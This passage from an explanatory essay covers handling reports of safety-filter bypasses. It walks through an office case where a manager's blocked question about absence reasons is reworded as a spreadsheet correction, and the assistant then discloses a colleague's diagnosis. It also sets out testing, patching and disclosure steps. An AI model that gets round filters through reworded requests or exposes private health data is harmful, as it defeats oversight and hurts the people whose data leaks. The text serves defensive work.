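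Temporary secrecy works less well for a bypass that relies on a harmless-looking request than for a software flaw. A software flaw may take weeks to rediscover, but anyone who hears about "fix this code" can use it immediately, and programmers will stumble on it on their own, so the developer should assume that other people already know about it.

### Handling a report in the office

The office administrator needs a procedure too. Suppose she hasn't yet limited what the assistant can read. Managers keep a spreadsheet of employees' absences and the reasons they gave, which are often vague. A manager asks which of the reasons are wrong. The filter blocks the question because the assistant would have to compare the reasons with medical files. He then asks the assistant to correct the spreadsheet. The filter allows this request, and the assistant changes "flu" to "depression" beside a colleague's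 name. The colleague sees the change and complains.

1. The administrator reproduces the bypass. The assistant's answers vary, so she sends each request 20 times, using invented medical files, and saves the tool calls along with the answers.
2. She checks what the manager could have found out anyway. He has no access to the medical folder and the colleague hadn't told him, so the assistant gave him something new. If he could have read the diagnosis in a shared calendar, she would have to fix the calendar first.
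3. She scores it. The technique works on everyone in the spreadsheet, takes one sentence, and is easy for a well-meaning manager to discover by accident. It is serious on all four axes.
4. She stops the harm before looking for the cause, by turning off spreadsheet editing for managers that afternoon. Then she works on a permanent patch.
5. She writes 20 requests that involve other operations but need the same medical facts, and 50 harmless edits to the same spreadsheet, such as correcting a date.
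6. She adds all of these to her regression tests, which check that an old fault hasn't come back, and reruns them whenever the rule, the filter or the model behind it changes.
7. She tells the people affected.

Her definition of harm already covers the request, because it applies to any operation. The classifier did not detect that correcting a reason means looking it up. Her first patch is a sentence in the policy that forbids correcting the absence spreadsheet for managers. This patch does badly in her tests, so she replaces it with one that prevents the assistant from reading the medical folder while it edits a spreadsheet.

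| Test | Before | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported request, reworded 20 ways: diagnoses disclosed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 related requests: diagnoses disclosed | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| 50 harmless edits: blocked | 1 | 14 | 1 |

The first patch looks perfect if she tests only what the colleague reported, but it stops just one of the 13 related disclosures and blocks more than a quarter of the harmless edits. In a table like this, Anthropic's 99% belongs in the first row, for the reported bypass. Its admission about routine coding belongs in the third row, for harmless edits, though it gave no number. Anthropic has published nothing for the second row, which covers related disclosures.

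The administrator could use the second patch because editing a spreadsheet doesn't require medical files. Anthropic had no similar option, because taking away a model's ability to find faults in code would also take away its ability to repair them.

The last step is to notify others besides the colleague who complained. If the logs show that the assistant changed other employees' reasons, the administrator, not a manager, should tell them. She should also tell the filter's supplier, because its other customers probably have the same problem. Developers have a formal arrangement for sharing such information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on weaknesses, including jailbreaks. In a separate brief, the Forum warns against confusing this kind of exchange with incident reporting or response.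 A message meant to help another company patch its filter has to include the technique, but a message to an employee should tell her what somebody learned about her without explaining how to do it again.

### Verified access for professionals

The last part of the "fix this code" dispute concerns professionals, such as penetration testers, who need what the filter blocks. For now, Anthropic blocks them from using Fable 5 for this work. Its Cyber Verification Program is one way for accepted organisations to avoid such blocks.

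Verified access would have removed most of the disagreement between Anthropic and Moussouris. The public version could keep its wide safety margin, and a company's security team could ask for a review, a repair and a test without searching for wording that gets through. The government seems to have found the idea persuasive and given more weight to knowing who the users were than to the filter. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed under controls for another four days.

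A developer can verify that a user works for a respectable security firm, but this doesn't show whose code he has pasted in. Anyone can legitimately download open-source code, and a flaw in it may affect thousands of organisations that have no connection to the user. The developer still has to rely on the firm's good conduct and on monitoring afterwards.

An operator also needs a way to tell its users apart before a bypass is reported. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't tell which users the order covered. An operator that already knows who its users are can restrict only the group a report concerns.
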